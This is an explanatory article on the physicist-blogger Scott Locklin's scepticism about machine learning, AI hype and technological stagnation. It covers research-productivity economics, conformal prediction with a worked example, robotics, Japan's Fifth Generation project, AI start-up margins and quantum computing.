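# Scott Locklin's scepticism about machine learning and AI doom

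## Who is Scott Locklin, and what is the case that technology has slowed down?

Scott Locklin is a physicist by training who writes about science and technology, mainly on the blog *Locklin on Science*. He is best known for attacking technologies he considers oversold, including quantum computing, nanotechnology and much of artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks the people who build and sell machine learning promise more than it can deliver. He also rejects AI doom, the claim that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. The view that important technological progress has slowed since roughly the middle of the twentieth century, usually called the stagnation thesis, underlies both positions.

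Machine learning is software that fits its behaviour to data instead of following rules written by hand. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which are webs of simple, adjustable calculations. It has been the method behind most AI since about 2012. A large language model, or LLM, is a deep-learning system trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches humans across the full range of mental work. The singularity is a predicted point at which AI that improves AI makes progress extremely fast.

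### Career and publications

In the post *Conditional probability*, Locklin (2026) recalls that his physics education was good but gave him almost no exposure to the idea that the chance of an event depends on what one already knows. The idea became important to him only in commercial work, such as calculating probable ad impressions. In a post from the previous month, which warns readers against graduate school in physics, he writes that funding problems in the mid-1990s set back his doctoral research and that he took time out for technology consulting. After finishing, he passed up the chance to stay in the field because academic careers like the ones he saw around him did not appeal to him. The blogger Pollack, responding to one of Locklin's articles, described him as a financial analyst.

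Locklin approaches machine learning from its statistical side, and has been paid to use such methods. He calls the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability as an extension of logic, "the patron saint of physicists who make the jump to data science". He writes about many other subjects as an amateur, and sometimes admits it. In January 2026 the blog's front page held posts on vitamins in rice, cholesterol and tyre dust, along with reviews of Plutarch and of a history of Venice. On Substack, a newsletter platform where he also publishes, Locklin (2025) wrote about a Cold War bomber, beta decay and exercise science. He says that exercise science is not a science, and says the same of computer science and economics.

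Locklin's style is abrasive. One 2019 post is titled *Quantum computing as a field is obvious bullshit*, and most of the others contain insults to officials, academics and whole professions. Locklin justifies this with a line from the American journalist H. L. Mencken: "One horse-laugh is worth ten thousand syllogisms." Mencken thought that a revered doctrine can survive because nobody dares to doubt it, and that mockery shows people it is safe to do so. This argument has some merit where experts' careers depend on the doctrine. But people can laugh at a true theory as easily as at a false one, and a verdict such as "obviously fake" includes no date or probability that would let anyone score it later.

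*Conditional probability* combines a sound explanation with ridicule that makes a tentative argument seem certain. Locklin explains the concept with a pack of cards. The chance of drawing an ace is 4 in 52, but after ten cards without an ace it is 4 in 42. He later dismisses quantum computers using Jaynes's idea that conditional probability removes the mystery from quantum entanglement, but then concedes that he is "in no position to adjudicate" whether Jaynes was right.

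### The comparison with 1959

Others share Locklin's view that technology has slowed. The Roots of Progress essay *Technological stagnation* names the investor Peter Thiel and the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon as the view's main promoters, and dates the slowdown from about 1970. The blogger who wrote it found the arguments unconvincing at first but was persuaded after studying them.

Locklin's own version appeared in *The Myth of Technological Progress*, an article in the online magazine Alternative Right. Pollack summarised it as arguing that real technological progress has slowed in recent decades and in places has gone backwards, as when the United States abandoned its manned space programme and airlines stopped flying supersonic passenger jets. The Glittering Eye's *The Technological Evolution* reproduces a long passage that very probably comes from the same article. In it,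 Locklin argues that technology changed almost everything about ordinary life between 1909 and 1959 but changed little in the following fifty years or so, because the world of 1959 already had computers, international telephone calls, routine jet travel, atomic power, supersonic fighters, television, the transistor and car engines much like modern ones.

Locklin admits two large exceptions, space flight and the microelectronics that grew out of it, though he says people had mostly abandoned space flight. He dismisses computer networks as a change in how office workers waste time and whom advertisers pay. He classes most of the rest as refinements, or as the spread to ordinary people of things that only a few had before.

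The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, whom The Glittering Eye quotes alongside Locklin, makes the same comparison using his own life and his grandmother's. Nordmann was born in 1956 and has mainly seen the growth of computing, along with the contraceptive pill. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, plastics, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Over her lifetime, child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent. The mortality figure makes this a stronger case than a list of inventions would be, because it measures a benefit to people.

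Locklin still held this view in December 2025, when he reviewed *Invention and Innovation*, a 2023 book by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil. He wrote that the great period of technological change has "mostly been over for decades", and complained that people behave as though inventions on the scale of refrigeration and gas turbines were still arriving, when they are getting Twitter and better phone batteries. Smil sorts his cases into inventions that later did harm, such as leaded petrol; inventions that disappointed, such as airships; and things that nobody has managed to build, such as fusion reactors. Locklin noted with approval that Smil was already sceptical about the excitement over AI.

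He made a similar complaint about molecular nanotechnology, the engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that would assemble objects atom by atom. Locklin considers it premature speculation that has given science and engineering nothing useful, though he allows that technologies with comparable powers may arrive one day. He also suggests that Drexler made serious errors in physics, but is not very clear about what they are. His critique is therefore a stronger argument that the field lacks results than that such machines are impossible.

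Nanotechnology matters here because believers in the singularity counted on it. Pollack describes the singularity as the expected result of accelerating advances in nanotechnology, medicine, genetic engineering, computer science, neurobiology and AI, with each field speeding up the others until they cause a break in history. If most of these fields have advanced slowly, and if AI and a cure for cancer have been expected soon for forty years, the forecast has no acceleration to extrapolate from.

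Readers objected at once. A commenter on the blog The Glittering Eye argued that a difference in degree can become a difference in kind. All the computers of 1959 together, the commenter said, would have needed years to do the encryption that a phone does when its owner logs in to a secure website. Another, who did statistical work, guessed that one person with a computer now did what ten or twenty had done in 1959. The blogger thought Locklin had overlooked new materials, and a commenter added biotechnology. Pollack agreed that many promised technologies had failed to appear, but thought the growth in computing power had been revolutionary.

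Much of this disagreement is about how to measure progress. Locklin argues that "man's power over nature" has stood still, and by that measure faster engines count for a lot and faster calculation for rather little. The measure is defensible, but it nearly guarantees that software, including AI, won't count as major progress. His list is better evidence of a slowdown in transport and energy than in computing.

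### What economists have measured

Growth figures alone cannot settle whether technology has slowed down, because economies grow for several reasons. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026), a summary of the economic historian Joel Mokyr's Nobel lecture, lists four: the accumulation of capital, gains from trade and specialisation, better institutions, and technological progress, which makes goods cheaper or better or creates new ones. Locklin's thesis is about technological progress, and a country can grow for years without it by building more of what its people already know how to build.

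The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at technology more directly. They began from a simple relation:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort

They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. Research productivity is growth per effective researcher. For the United States as a whole, effort rose about 23-fold from the 1930s while growth did not rise with it, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or a little over 5 percent a year. At that rate, productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

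An economy-wide figure could mislead, since researchers might be spreading themselves over more products, so Bloom and colleagues also examined single technologies. Their best example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but by the 2010s it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity in crop yields and medicine.

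These results give Locklin partial support. Each new advance takes far more research effort than it used to, as one would expect if inventors had already made the easier discoveries. Yet chips kept improving by about 35 percent a year throughout, so progress in that field did not stagnate. The findings also fit awkwardly with Locklin's view that institutions are to blame. He writes that science made far more progress when governments were not paying for it, and that agencies which were once inventive now spend their time on battles they have already won. Bad institutions might well account for some of the decline, but they are a less natural explanation for chips, where research productivity fell even though competing private firms did much of the work.

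Others dispute that there was a slowdown. Nintil's *No Great Technological Stagnation* argues that even breakthrough innovation, which is hard to measure, has not slowed. Some researchers do find a fall in innovations per person, but in their figures it began in 1905, so it is a doubtful cause of weak growth after 1970. The early date is an even bigger problem for Locklin, because the decline would then have continued throughout the half-century he considers the great age of invention. Nintil does accept that productivity across an economy can slow while individual technologies keep improving.

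### Why a slow past does not rule out a fast future

A writer at VoxEU, answering Gordon and Cowen, objected that history is always a bad guide to the future. The objection applies to people who confidently predict a singularity as much as to those who predict stagnation. It is especially strong against Locklin because his comparison depends on the pace of technology having changed drastically within one lifetime. If the pace could fall that far after 1959, it could also rise again.

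That might happen because, in the relation that Bloom and colleagues used, growth depends on research effort as well as research productivity. Effort has so far been limited by the supply of trained people, and AI that could do research would loosen that limit. Better technology would then supply more and better artificial researchers, but each advance would also make the next one harder to find. Whether growth kept accelerating would depend on which effect was stronger.

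Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 percent a year while chips improved by 35 percent a year, so each 1 percent improvement lowered research productivity by only about 0.2 percent. If a 1 percent improvement in chips also enlarged the research effort by more than 0.2 percent, progress would speed up, at least until transistors reached their physical limits. For the economy as a whole, each 1 percent gain in general technology would have to enlarge the research effort by more than about 3 percent, which is much harder. Runaway progress in computing alone is therefore easier to reconcile with the historical record than runaway progress that extends to medicine, energy and transport.

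## Which machine learning does Locklin value, and which does Locklin call oversold?

Locklin has doubts about AI, but he has used machine learning at work and likes much of it. He set out his preferences in *Neglected Machine Learning Ideas* (2014), written two years after deep learning began winning the main image-recognition contests. He complained that most textbooks collect the popular techniques without explaining what each one is good for, and listed the subjects he thought authors and academics had overlooked.

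### The methods he thought neglected

Much of the list concerns data that arrive in sequence and are mostly noise, which is what people in finance and advertising usually have. One entry is online learning, in which a model updates as each new piece of data arrives instead of training once on a complete set. Locklin thought that anyone working with time series, such as daily prices, was already doing this in some sense, and that people who ignored the order of their data were probably wasting information or overfitting (fitting accidents in the training data that won't recur). He also wanted a proper treatment of learning from very noisy data, and said he had written powerful programs of that kind himself.

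Locklin considered feature engineering, the work of choosing which measurements to give a model, very important. A program that sorts documents, for example, does much better if someone first converts each document into word counts weighted toward rare words. In image processing, he considered hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes enormously important.

Locklin also listed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and a family of methods from data compression that predict the next symbol in a sequence. He called the backgammon programs that came out of reinforcement learning one of the field's great triumphs. He traced sequence prediction to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and gave the example of a search engine predicting the rest of a query.

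Some of this has held up very well. Developers now train LLMs mainly to predict the next piece of a text, then improve them with reinforcement learning. Locklin's remarks on features have held up less well. Deep networks learn their own features from raw pixels, sound or text, and in image recognition these already outperformed hand-designed ones when Locklin was writing. Feature engineering still matters for the tables of figures that banks and shops keep, but Locklin treated it as a general requirement for success, and deep learning has automated a large part of it.

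### Deep learning and the missing winter forecast

Locklin criticised deep learning itself only mildly in 2014, without calling the field a fraud or suggesting that it was about to fail. He described it as a bunch of unfinished ideas that "have no real unifying theme", but said people had still managed to write good accounts of it. He credited part of its success to dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them.

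The remark about a missing theme was fair and still partly is, since engineers choose network designs largely by experiment. But the lack of a theme is weak evidence about whether networks are useful, because steam engines ran for more than a century before anyone worked out the thermodynamics behind them.

By December 2025 Locklin was complaining about an "AI hypewagon", his term for how people promote the technology. There is good evidence of overselling from before ChatGPT. Verbeke, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Business*, cite a review that started from 2,212 studies on detecting COVID-19 in chest images and found no model fit for clinical use. Many researchers had trained their models on small data sets, so the reviewers recommended, among other things, that researchers report how uncertain their models' predictions were.

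A sceptic can make "oversold" testable by forecasting an AI winter, a period in which funding and interest in AI collapse after promises fail. Locklin made no such forecast in the 2014 article, and his later jibe included no date or threshold. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a forecast by William Eden, who thought AI systems were too unreliable and too hard to understand, and would not get much better or might not be profitable. The post counts a winter only if annual global investment in AI falls by at least half, and gives that a 5 percent chance by 2030. It dates earlier winters from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993.

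Before the LLM boom, worries about a new AI winter centred on self-driving vehicles. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* linked scientists' fears to the promises that Elon Musk and others had made about these vehicles. Those promises were not met by their original dates. But investment kept growing because deep learning had other uses, and by December 2026 it had not come close to halving. A sceptic who was right about the cars could therefore still have lost a bet on an AI winter.

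### How conformal prediction works

Of the entries on Locklin's list, conformal prediction best shows what he wants from machine learning. The method turns any model's predictions into ranges or sets with a guaranteed error rate. In 2014 Locklin said he would be surprised if any of his readers had heard of it. He wanted well-founded error bars for machine learning, including for models that keep learning as data arrive, and thought the standard textbook techniques did not provide them. Two years later he wrote a post about it, *Predicting with confidence: the best machine learning idea you never heard of*. *Conformal Prediction*, a web page of reading suggestions, lists the post among its introductions.

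In lecture slides, the Stanford University statistician Emmanuel Candès illustrates the need for a margin of error with a student's predicted grade average of 3.62, followed by a plus-or-minus sign and a question mark (Candes 2020). Basing the margin on the model's errors on its training data would usually make it too small, because the model has already been adjusted to fit those cases.

The simplest form of conformal prediction, called the split version, avoids this by holding some data back:

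1. Divide the data at random into two parts, and fit the model to one of them.
2. Have the model predict each of the *n* cases in the other part, and record the size of each error, ignoring whether the prediction was too high or too low.
3. Choose *a*, the share of misses one is willing to accept. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up to a whole number. Call this error *q*.
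4. For each new case, give the range from the prediction minus *q* to the prediction plus *q*.

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a delivery will take, and a firm tests it on 19 deliveries that were not in its training data. The errors in minutes, from smallest to largest, are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 31. The firm will accept one miss in ten, so *a* is 0.1 and the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 12 minutes. If the model predicts 40 minutes for the next delivery, the firm should quote a range of 28 to 52 minutes.

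The 90 percent figure comes from ranking the new delivery's error by size along with the other 19. If nothing distinguishes the new delivery from the rest, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. The range contains the true time whenever the new error is among the 18 smallest, which has an 18 in 20 chance. The method needs at least nine held-out cases to give a finite range at 90 percent, because with fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of errors available.

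This argument holds even for a bad model, whose large errors produce wide ranges that still contain the truth as often as promised. In *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2007) use "validity" for meeting the promised error rate and "efficiency" for the narrowness of the ranges. Validity is automatic, so a designer only needs to work on efficiency. Gammerman and Vovk contrast this with Bayesian prediction, the tradition of Locklin's hero Jaynes, which starts from an explicit model of how the data arise. When that model is badly wrong, conformal ranges widen but stay valid, while Bayesian ranges can be misleading without looking any worse.

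The method also works for choosing among categories. Gammerman and Vovk tested a version of it on 9,298 images of handwritten digits, training it on 7,291 and testing it on the rest. For each new image, their program tries all ten digits as labels and measures how strange the image would look among the training examples under each label. A label's score is the share of examples at least as strange as the new one. In one case the label 6 scored 100 percent and no other label scored above 0.11 percent, so the program could safely answer 6. In another, the best label was 4 with a score of only 1.43 percent, and the true answer was 6. The low score was a warning that the image resembled nothing the program had learned, whereas an ordinary classifier would have answered 4 without any warning.

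### What the guarantee leaves out

The counting argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the cases, old and new, is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one unchanging source, but fails if, for example, a city digs up its main road between the old deliveries and the new ones. If the roadworks doubled every error in the example, a margin of 12 minutes would cover only the deliveries whose error used to be 6 minutes or less. That is 12 of the 19, or 63 percent, rather than the 90 percent the firm advertises.

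This is awkward for Locklin, because markets change constantly and time series are the data he cares about most. Gammerman and Vovk provide part of what he asked for. They can prove that the share of errors stays close to the chosen level when a model predicts cases one at a time and learns each answer before the next, but they still assume that the source of the data doesn't change. Researchers have since built versions that widen the ranges after a run of misses and narrow them after a run of successes. These keep the long-run error rate near its target even when the data drift, though they can do badly for a while after a sudden change.

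Coverage is also an average over cases. If four-fifths of deliveries are in town, and the range covers 97.5 percent of those but only 60 percent of deliveries in the country, overall coverage is exactly 90 percent, but that figure misleads a customer in the country. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90 percent coverage for every individual case and keep its ranges usefully narrow. The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out samples. With 19 cases, roughly one sample in twelve would give a margin with true coverage below 80 percent. With a thousand cases, coverage would seldom be more than two points from its target.

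These distinctions affect medical decisions. If conformal prediction cannot place a patient in one group or the other at 90 percent, the doctor learns that the model cannot classify this patient at that standard, not that the patient has a 90 percent chance of anything. One commenter suggested this reading in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), a discussion on a Columbia University statistics blog.

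The computer scientist Ben Recht has criticised conformal prediction as a way to express uncertainty. In *conformal prediction and people*, a reply on the same blog, Jessica (2024) accepted that any number used this way is an incomplete account of what people don't know, but still often found one more useful than a prediction alone. That seems right for the delivery firm, which handles many similar cases and can check its miss rate every month. It is less reassuring for someone facing a single decision or a very rare disaster. Split conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 held-out cases to guarantee a finite range with an error rate of one in a million.

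Locklin was early in recommending conformal prediction, which now seems well established among specialists but still unfamiliar to many people who could use it. In *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* (2021), Jessica reported that Michael Jordan, a prominent machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had said that measuring uncertainty had long been a niche topic in the field but that this might be changing. IBM had just released a free toolkit for it. By 2025 Verbeke and colleagues were teaching conformal prediction in a business textbook. But *Notes on Conformal Prediction and Testing* (2026) is by a blogger who had searched for such a method for years and came across it only recently.

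Locklin's enthusiasm suggests that he judges a technique by whether it comes with an error rate that its users can check. That standard is sensible, but a neural network that nobody understands can meet it as well as a simple formula can, because conformal prediction doesn't depend on how the model works. Deep learning's lack of a unifying theory is therefore no reason to distrust a network's predictions. A better reason is that most developers supply them without any measure of reliability. Verbeke and colleagues point out that a model trained only on cats and dogs will confidently call a camel one or the other.

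### Robots and driverless cars

Robots are a hard test of machine intelligence because they constantly encounter unfamiliar objects and a wrong guess can sometimes have serious consequences. Locklin wrote a post about this, *Open problems in robotics*. Roboticists have also said which problems they consider solved and unsolved, and recent experience is relevant to several of them.

Robot navigation is largely solved. In his talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025), co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, described simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) as mature. SLAM is the task of mapping an unknown place while tracking one's own position in it. Brooks added that robots can now detect people and their postures in real time, and that phones and electric scooters have made cameras, motors and batteries cheap. He called this a golden age for putting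 robots to work, but warned that a demonstration video is not enough to show that a robot is ready.

Handling objects is harder, and here Brooks is a severe critic. According to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, he predicted in September 2025 that investors would lose a lot of money on today's humanoid robots over the next 15 years, and that people would mostly forget the machines. The robotics researcher Chris Paxton disagreed. Carmakers including BMW and Mercedes-Benz have tried out humanoids in their factories. These trials cannot yet show whether Brooks is right, since his forecast has many years to run, but unlike staged videos, they test the machines on real handling work.

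How reliable a factory robot has to be depends on the consequences of a failure. A robot that handles a thousand parts in a shift and succeeds in 96 percent of its attempts will fail on about 40 of them. A factory can accept that if the robot detects its failures and a worker is nearby, but not if each failure stops the line.

LLMs can help direct robots too. Since 2022 researchers have used them to break an instruction into steps and to revise the plan when a step fails. The robot carries out the steps with movement skills it has learned separately. This counts against the idea that intelligence learned from text has no use in the physical world, though things can still go wrong in a real room when the plan is sensible.

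Laboratory work shows how much that can matter. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* describes how drug companies were using machines to screen hundreds of thousands of compounds a day by the 1990s. The machines repeated fixed movements in tightly controlled conditions, and a stuck cap or a misplaced tube could stop them. Start-ups such as Medra AI are now trying to build laboratory robots that can adapt. The older machines were fast and precise but could not cope with surprises, which is where learning should help most.

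Driverless taxis have gone furthest from demonstration to daily use, but it took decades. According to Deccan Herald, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a car driving itself in Europe in 1987. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 33 years later. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across four American metropolitan areas, and it has since added others. But General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024.

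Brooks argues that such delays are normal. Linux first appeared in 1991, and Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012, although it was free and every computer science graduate student had known of it for years. Hardware takes longer because somebody has to build and pay for each machine. On this view, much of the wait for driverless taxis is weak evidence about the limits of machine intelligence.

Some of it does, though. Waymo's cars work within areas the company has chosen and prepared, but no firm yet sells a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. Verbeke and colleagues list obstacles to such a car, including cameras that struggle in poor light and radar that gives a coarse picture. They also mention a fatal 2016 collision between a Tesla car and a truck, which Tesla attributed to extremely rare circumstances. A taxi firm can avoid many rare circumstances by choosing its streets,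 but a car sold to the public has to handle whatever its owner encounters. Sceptics were right that the promised dates were far too early, but those who took the delay as proof that machines could not drive in city traffic were wrong.

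## Why does Locklin compare AI with other technology booms?

Locklin often judges a new technology by comparing it with others that attracted money and praise before they had much to show. In September 2025 Locklin published the post *Further examples of group madness in technology*, the sequel to an earlier list. Such comparisons can show that experts, officials and investors have been wrong together before. Whether they are wrong about AI depends on how closely its circumstances match the earlier ones. They match some cases much better than others among the three Locklin has written most sharply about: a Japanese computer project of the 1980s, the AI start-ups of about 2020, and quantum computing.

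### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project from 1982 to 1992. Engineers classified earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. MITI wanted the fifth to be distinguished by its ability to store knowledge, reason with it and converse in ordinary language. The planners also hoped to answer the charge that Japan used other countries' research without contributing any. Montana State University's *History of Prolog* describes the goal as an "epoch-making computer" that would use Prolog, a language for logic programming.

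A Prolog program consists of facts and rules instead of a list of instructions. Suppose it contains the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cal's parent, and the rule that X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y who is Z's parent. When a user asks who Cal's grandparent is, the computer searches for people who fit the rule, finds that Y can be Ben, and returns Ann.

Serious problems need enormous numbers of these steps, so the project's engineers built machines in which many processors worked at once. Two processors could try alternative rules or work on different conditions of the same rule. But the conditions share unknowns. In the example, Y must be Ben in both halves of the rule, so the processors must keep exchanging partial answers. To make this manageable, the engineers moved to a parallel language without Prolog's automatic search through alternatives. Programmers then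 had to write much of the search themselves, which removed part of the reason for using logic.

Foreign observers took the plan seriously. *Japanese supercomputer technology*, an article in *Science* from Los Alamos National Laboratory, judged that this project and a parallel one on fast computers would probably succeed, and warned that American military and economic research might come to depend on foreign machines. Edward Feigenbaum, who led one of the main groups building programs from human specialists' knowledge, co-wrote a book saying that America was in deep trouble unless it organised a response. But in notes for a review of the book, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1983) remarked that journalists like to hold a reader's attention by threatening him with death, and wrote of the rivalry, "It isn't a struggle to the death." American companies nevertheless formed a research consortium,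 and Britain started its own programme.

Histories often put the cost at $850 million, which appears to be the early planned budget, including money that MITI expected from industry. Press reports at the end of the project put the spending at a little over $400 million.

The project did not upset the world computer market or produce a machine that could translate effortlessly or reason like a person. It did leave working parallel machines, and KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* still describes it as a coherent research bet. But ordinary processors, which manufacturers sold in huge numbers, improved so fast that special hardware for logic soon lost its advantage. The other problem was that people had to write the knowledge down by hand. Such a program is limited roughly to what people put into it, and the more rules they add, the more likely the rules are to contradict one another.

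Locklin wrote about the project in 2019, when enthusiasm for AI was high again and China had replaced Japan as the feared competitor. He wrote that promising an intelligent talking computer in 1982 or 2019 was like promising to "build a web browser in 1492". He also argued that large projects succeed only when people can divide them into smaller problems. Apollo's engineers, for example, knew that they needed a bigger rocket and a way to dock two spacecraft, but nobody could have listed the smaller problems involved in building a machine that understands language.

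Locklin's argument explains well why MITI failed, but as a forecast it went wrong within about three years. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and LLMs now converse, translate and write programs, which is much of what the Japanese planners had promised. Whether LLMs are intelligent is disputable, but they arrived within a few years of his forecast, whereas a web browser was five centuries away in 1492. His reasoning failed because developers didn't need the missing list. They trained a large network on text, and it acquired many of the abilities that nobody had known how to specify. Part of the Japanese plan even looks better in hindsight, since LLMs also depend on many processors working in parallel.

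Today's AI development is also organised differently from the Fifth Generation project. MITI committed itself to logic programming before anyone knew whether it would scale, and a ten-year national plan is hard to change halfway. Today's leading developers are mostly private companies that compete and quickly copy whatever works. More than a billion people use AI, whereas few people outside research ever used a Fifth Generation machine. That popularity does not guarantee a profit, because a company can win many users by charging them less than it costs to serve them. The strongest remaining similarity is that nearly all the leading developers have bet on large neural networks running on similar chips, so a lasting limit in that approach would hurt them all.

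### The economics of AI start-ups

Locklin had discussed AI's profitability before chatbots became popular. In February 2020 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)* (Casado and Bornstein, 2020), an analysis of the AI companies it had dealt with. The paper reported that these companies often had gross margins of 50 to 60 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering a product. Comparable software companies kept 60 to 80 percent or more, because they could write a program once and sell it many times. Consultancies and other firms that sell their employees' labour kept 30 to 50 percent.

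Computing was the largest extra cost. AI companies often spent a quarter or more of their revenue on cloud computing, since running a model takes far more arithmetic than looking something up in a database, and developers have to retrain models as the data change. Many companies spent up to 10 or 15 percent of revenue on people who cleaned and labelled data. Others employed people to check or correct the model's output in real time. Casado and Bornstein noted that saving on computing tends to mean spending more on people, and vice versa, because either a machine or a person has to deal with every input.

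In some products, requests that were each rare made up 40 to 50 percent of what the software was supposed to do. Two carmakers might both want a system that spots defects, but need different training data because they had mounted their cameras in different places. The supplier therefore had to do a good deal of new work for each customer.

A hypothetical start-up with $10 million in revenue spends $2.5 million on computing, $1.25 million on data and $0.75 million on support and human checking. That leaves a gross profit of $5.5 million, a margin of 55 percent. A software company with the same revenue and a 75 percent margin has a gross profit of $7.5 million. If each spends another $5.5 million on engineers, salespeople and offices, the start-up breaks even and the software company makes $2 million.

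The evidence behind these percentages was fairly thin. Casado and Bornstein called the pattern anecdotal and took their margin figures for AI companies from several interviews with founders. They remained enthusiastic investors in AI and wanted founders to plan for high running costs rather than give up.

Locklin responded with a post titled *Andreessen-Horowitz craps on "AI" startups from a great height*. In a passage quoted in Grace's *AI: Big Hat, Some Cattle* (2020), he wrote that everyone in the business already knew about the problem. He argued that a model always needs some human supervision, even with unlimited and perfectly labelled data, and that what companies sell as a machine's work is generally "man amplified". He thought a firm should reconsider if it needs several specialists on half a million dollars a year to keep its neural network producing reasonable results. If the network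 makes only a few hundred human-level decisions a year, he argued, it might be cheaper to have people make them with better software.

The strength of that argument depends on how many decisions a system makes. If a specialist earning $500,000 a year maintains a system that makes 300 decisions a year, the salary adds about $1,667 to the cost of each. At 3 million decisions, it adds 17 cents. Locklin was probably right about many firms that built a separate model for each client. LLMs changed this because one developer can train a general model and sell access to thousands of businesses, which then share the cost of its specialists. Casado and Bornstein had already seen that start-ups with a single model for all their customers had far lower costs than those that trained one for each.

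By August 2023 a16z thought that generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content, avoided most of the problems that earlier AI start-ups had faced. To explain those problems, Casado and Wang (2023), in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, first imagined a cherry-picking robot that costs $20 million to develop if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, $200 million at 90 percent and $1 billion at 95 percent. A start-up that could not afford the more reliable robot would hire people to step in when its robot failed. Its investors would want growth, so it would hire more workers, and by the time it was large it would depend on them.

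They argued that generative AI was different, partly because many of its uses have no single correct answer. Someone who wants a picture or a story only has to like the result. A programmer can inspect generated code and ask again, doing the supervision that the company once had to pay for. The savings also looked enormous. Generating an image cost about a tenth of a cent and took one second, compared with at least $100 and an hour for a designer, which made the machine 100,000 times cheaper and 3,600 times faster.

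Those ratios overstate the machine's advantage, because they compare the electricity and chips needed for one attempt with the price of a finished job. A customer may reject twenty images before choosing one. Casado and Wang also applied their reasoning to legal briefs, where correctness matters a great deal and a lawyer who does not check the summary may get into trouble later. Locklin's phrase still describes much of what people do with LLMs, but the customer now supplies the "man", which is very good for the seller's margin and saves the buyer less than the price suggests.

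Low margins reappeared among companies that build applications on other firms' models. a16z's *Questioning Margins Is a Boring Cliche*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, conceded that cheap introductory plans with unlimited use tend to have low gross margins. It argued that companies can fix this by limiting their heaviest users, charging by use and sending easy requests to cheaper models. It also noted that critics once said similar things about Amazon and Netflix. That is true, but many other companies with thin margins went bankrupt, and a16z, as an investor in AI applications, has an interest in the comparison. It was right, however, that the price of a given level of ability was falling quickly.

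The drop has continued. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The table applies one 13-fold fall to the computing bill of the start-up above and keeps its other direct costs and its customers' usage the same.

| In millions of dollars | At the start | Computing 13 times cheaper, same prices | Computing 13 times cheaper, prices halved |
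|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Computing | 2.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Data, support and checking | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gross profit | 5.50 | 7.81 | 2.81 |
| Gross margin | 55% | 78% | 56% |

If the start-up can keep its prices, it has the margin of a good software company. If rivals force it to halve them, its margin returns to where it began and its gross profit falls to about half what it was. Customers may also use the savings to ask for more, or insist on the newest models, which a16z admits typically cost more than the previous generation did. Cheap computing therefore removes the cost that Casado and Bornstein thought most important, but not their worry that AI companies are easy to copy. According to a16z, developers moved in large numbers from Anthropic's Claude to GPT-5 when it came out. Such switching is reassuring for an application company that wants cheap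 suppliers, but worrying for anyone who has lent money to a supplier.

Such lending is now very large. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reported the Bank's view in November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The biggest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. Gross margin does not capture this risk because it leaves out most of the cost of developing the next model, so a company can make a healthy profit on every answer it sells and still fail to repay what it borrowed.

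A crash would support Locklin's view that investors had paid too much for AI, but it would not show that the technology doesn't work. Many early railway companies went bankrupt even though trains could carry passengers. Locklin's narrower 2020 argument has held up only in part. People are still in the loop for many tasks, but they cost the seller much less than he expected.

### Quantum computing

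Quantum computing has attracted a great deal of money but has much less practical use to show for it. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and it should solve certain problems far faster than any ordinary machine. Locklin dismissed the field in a 2019 post titled *Quantum computing as a field is obvious bullshit*. In September 2025 he named Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus's *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records* the "Best quantum computing paper of 2025". The paper is a joke with a serious point, and its equipment consists of an old home computer, an abacus and a dog.

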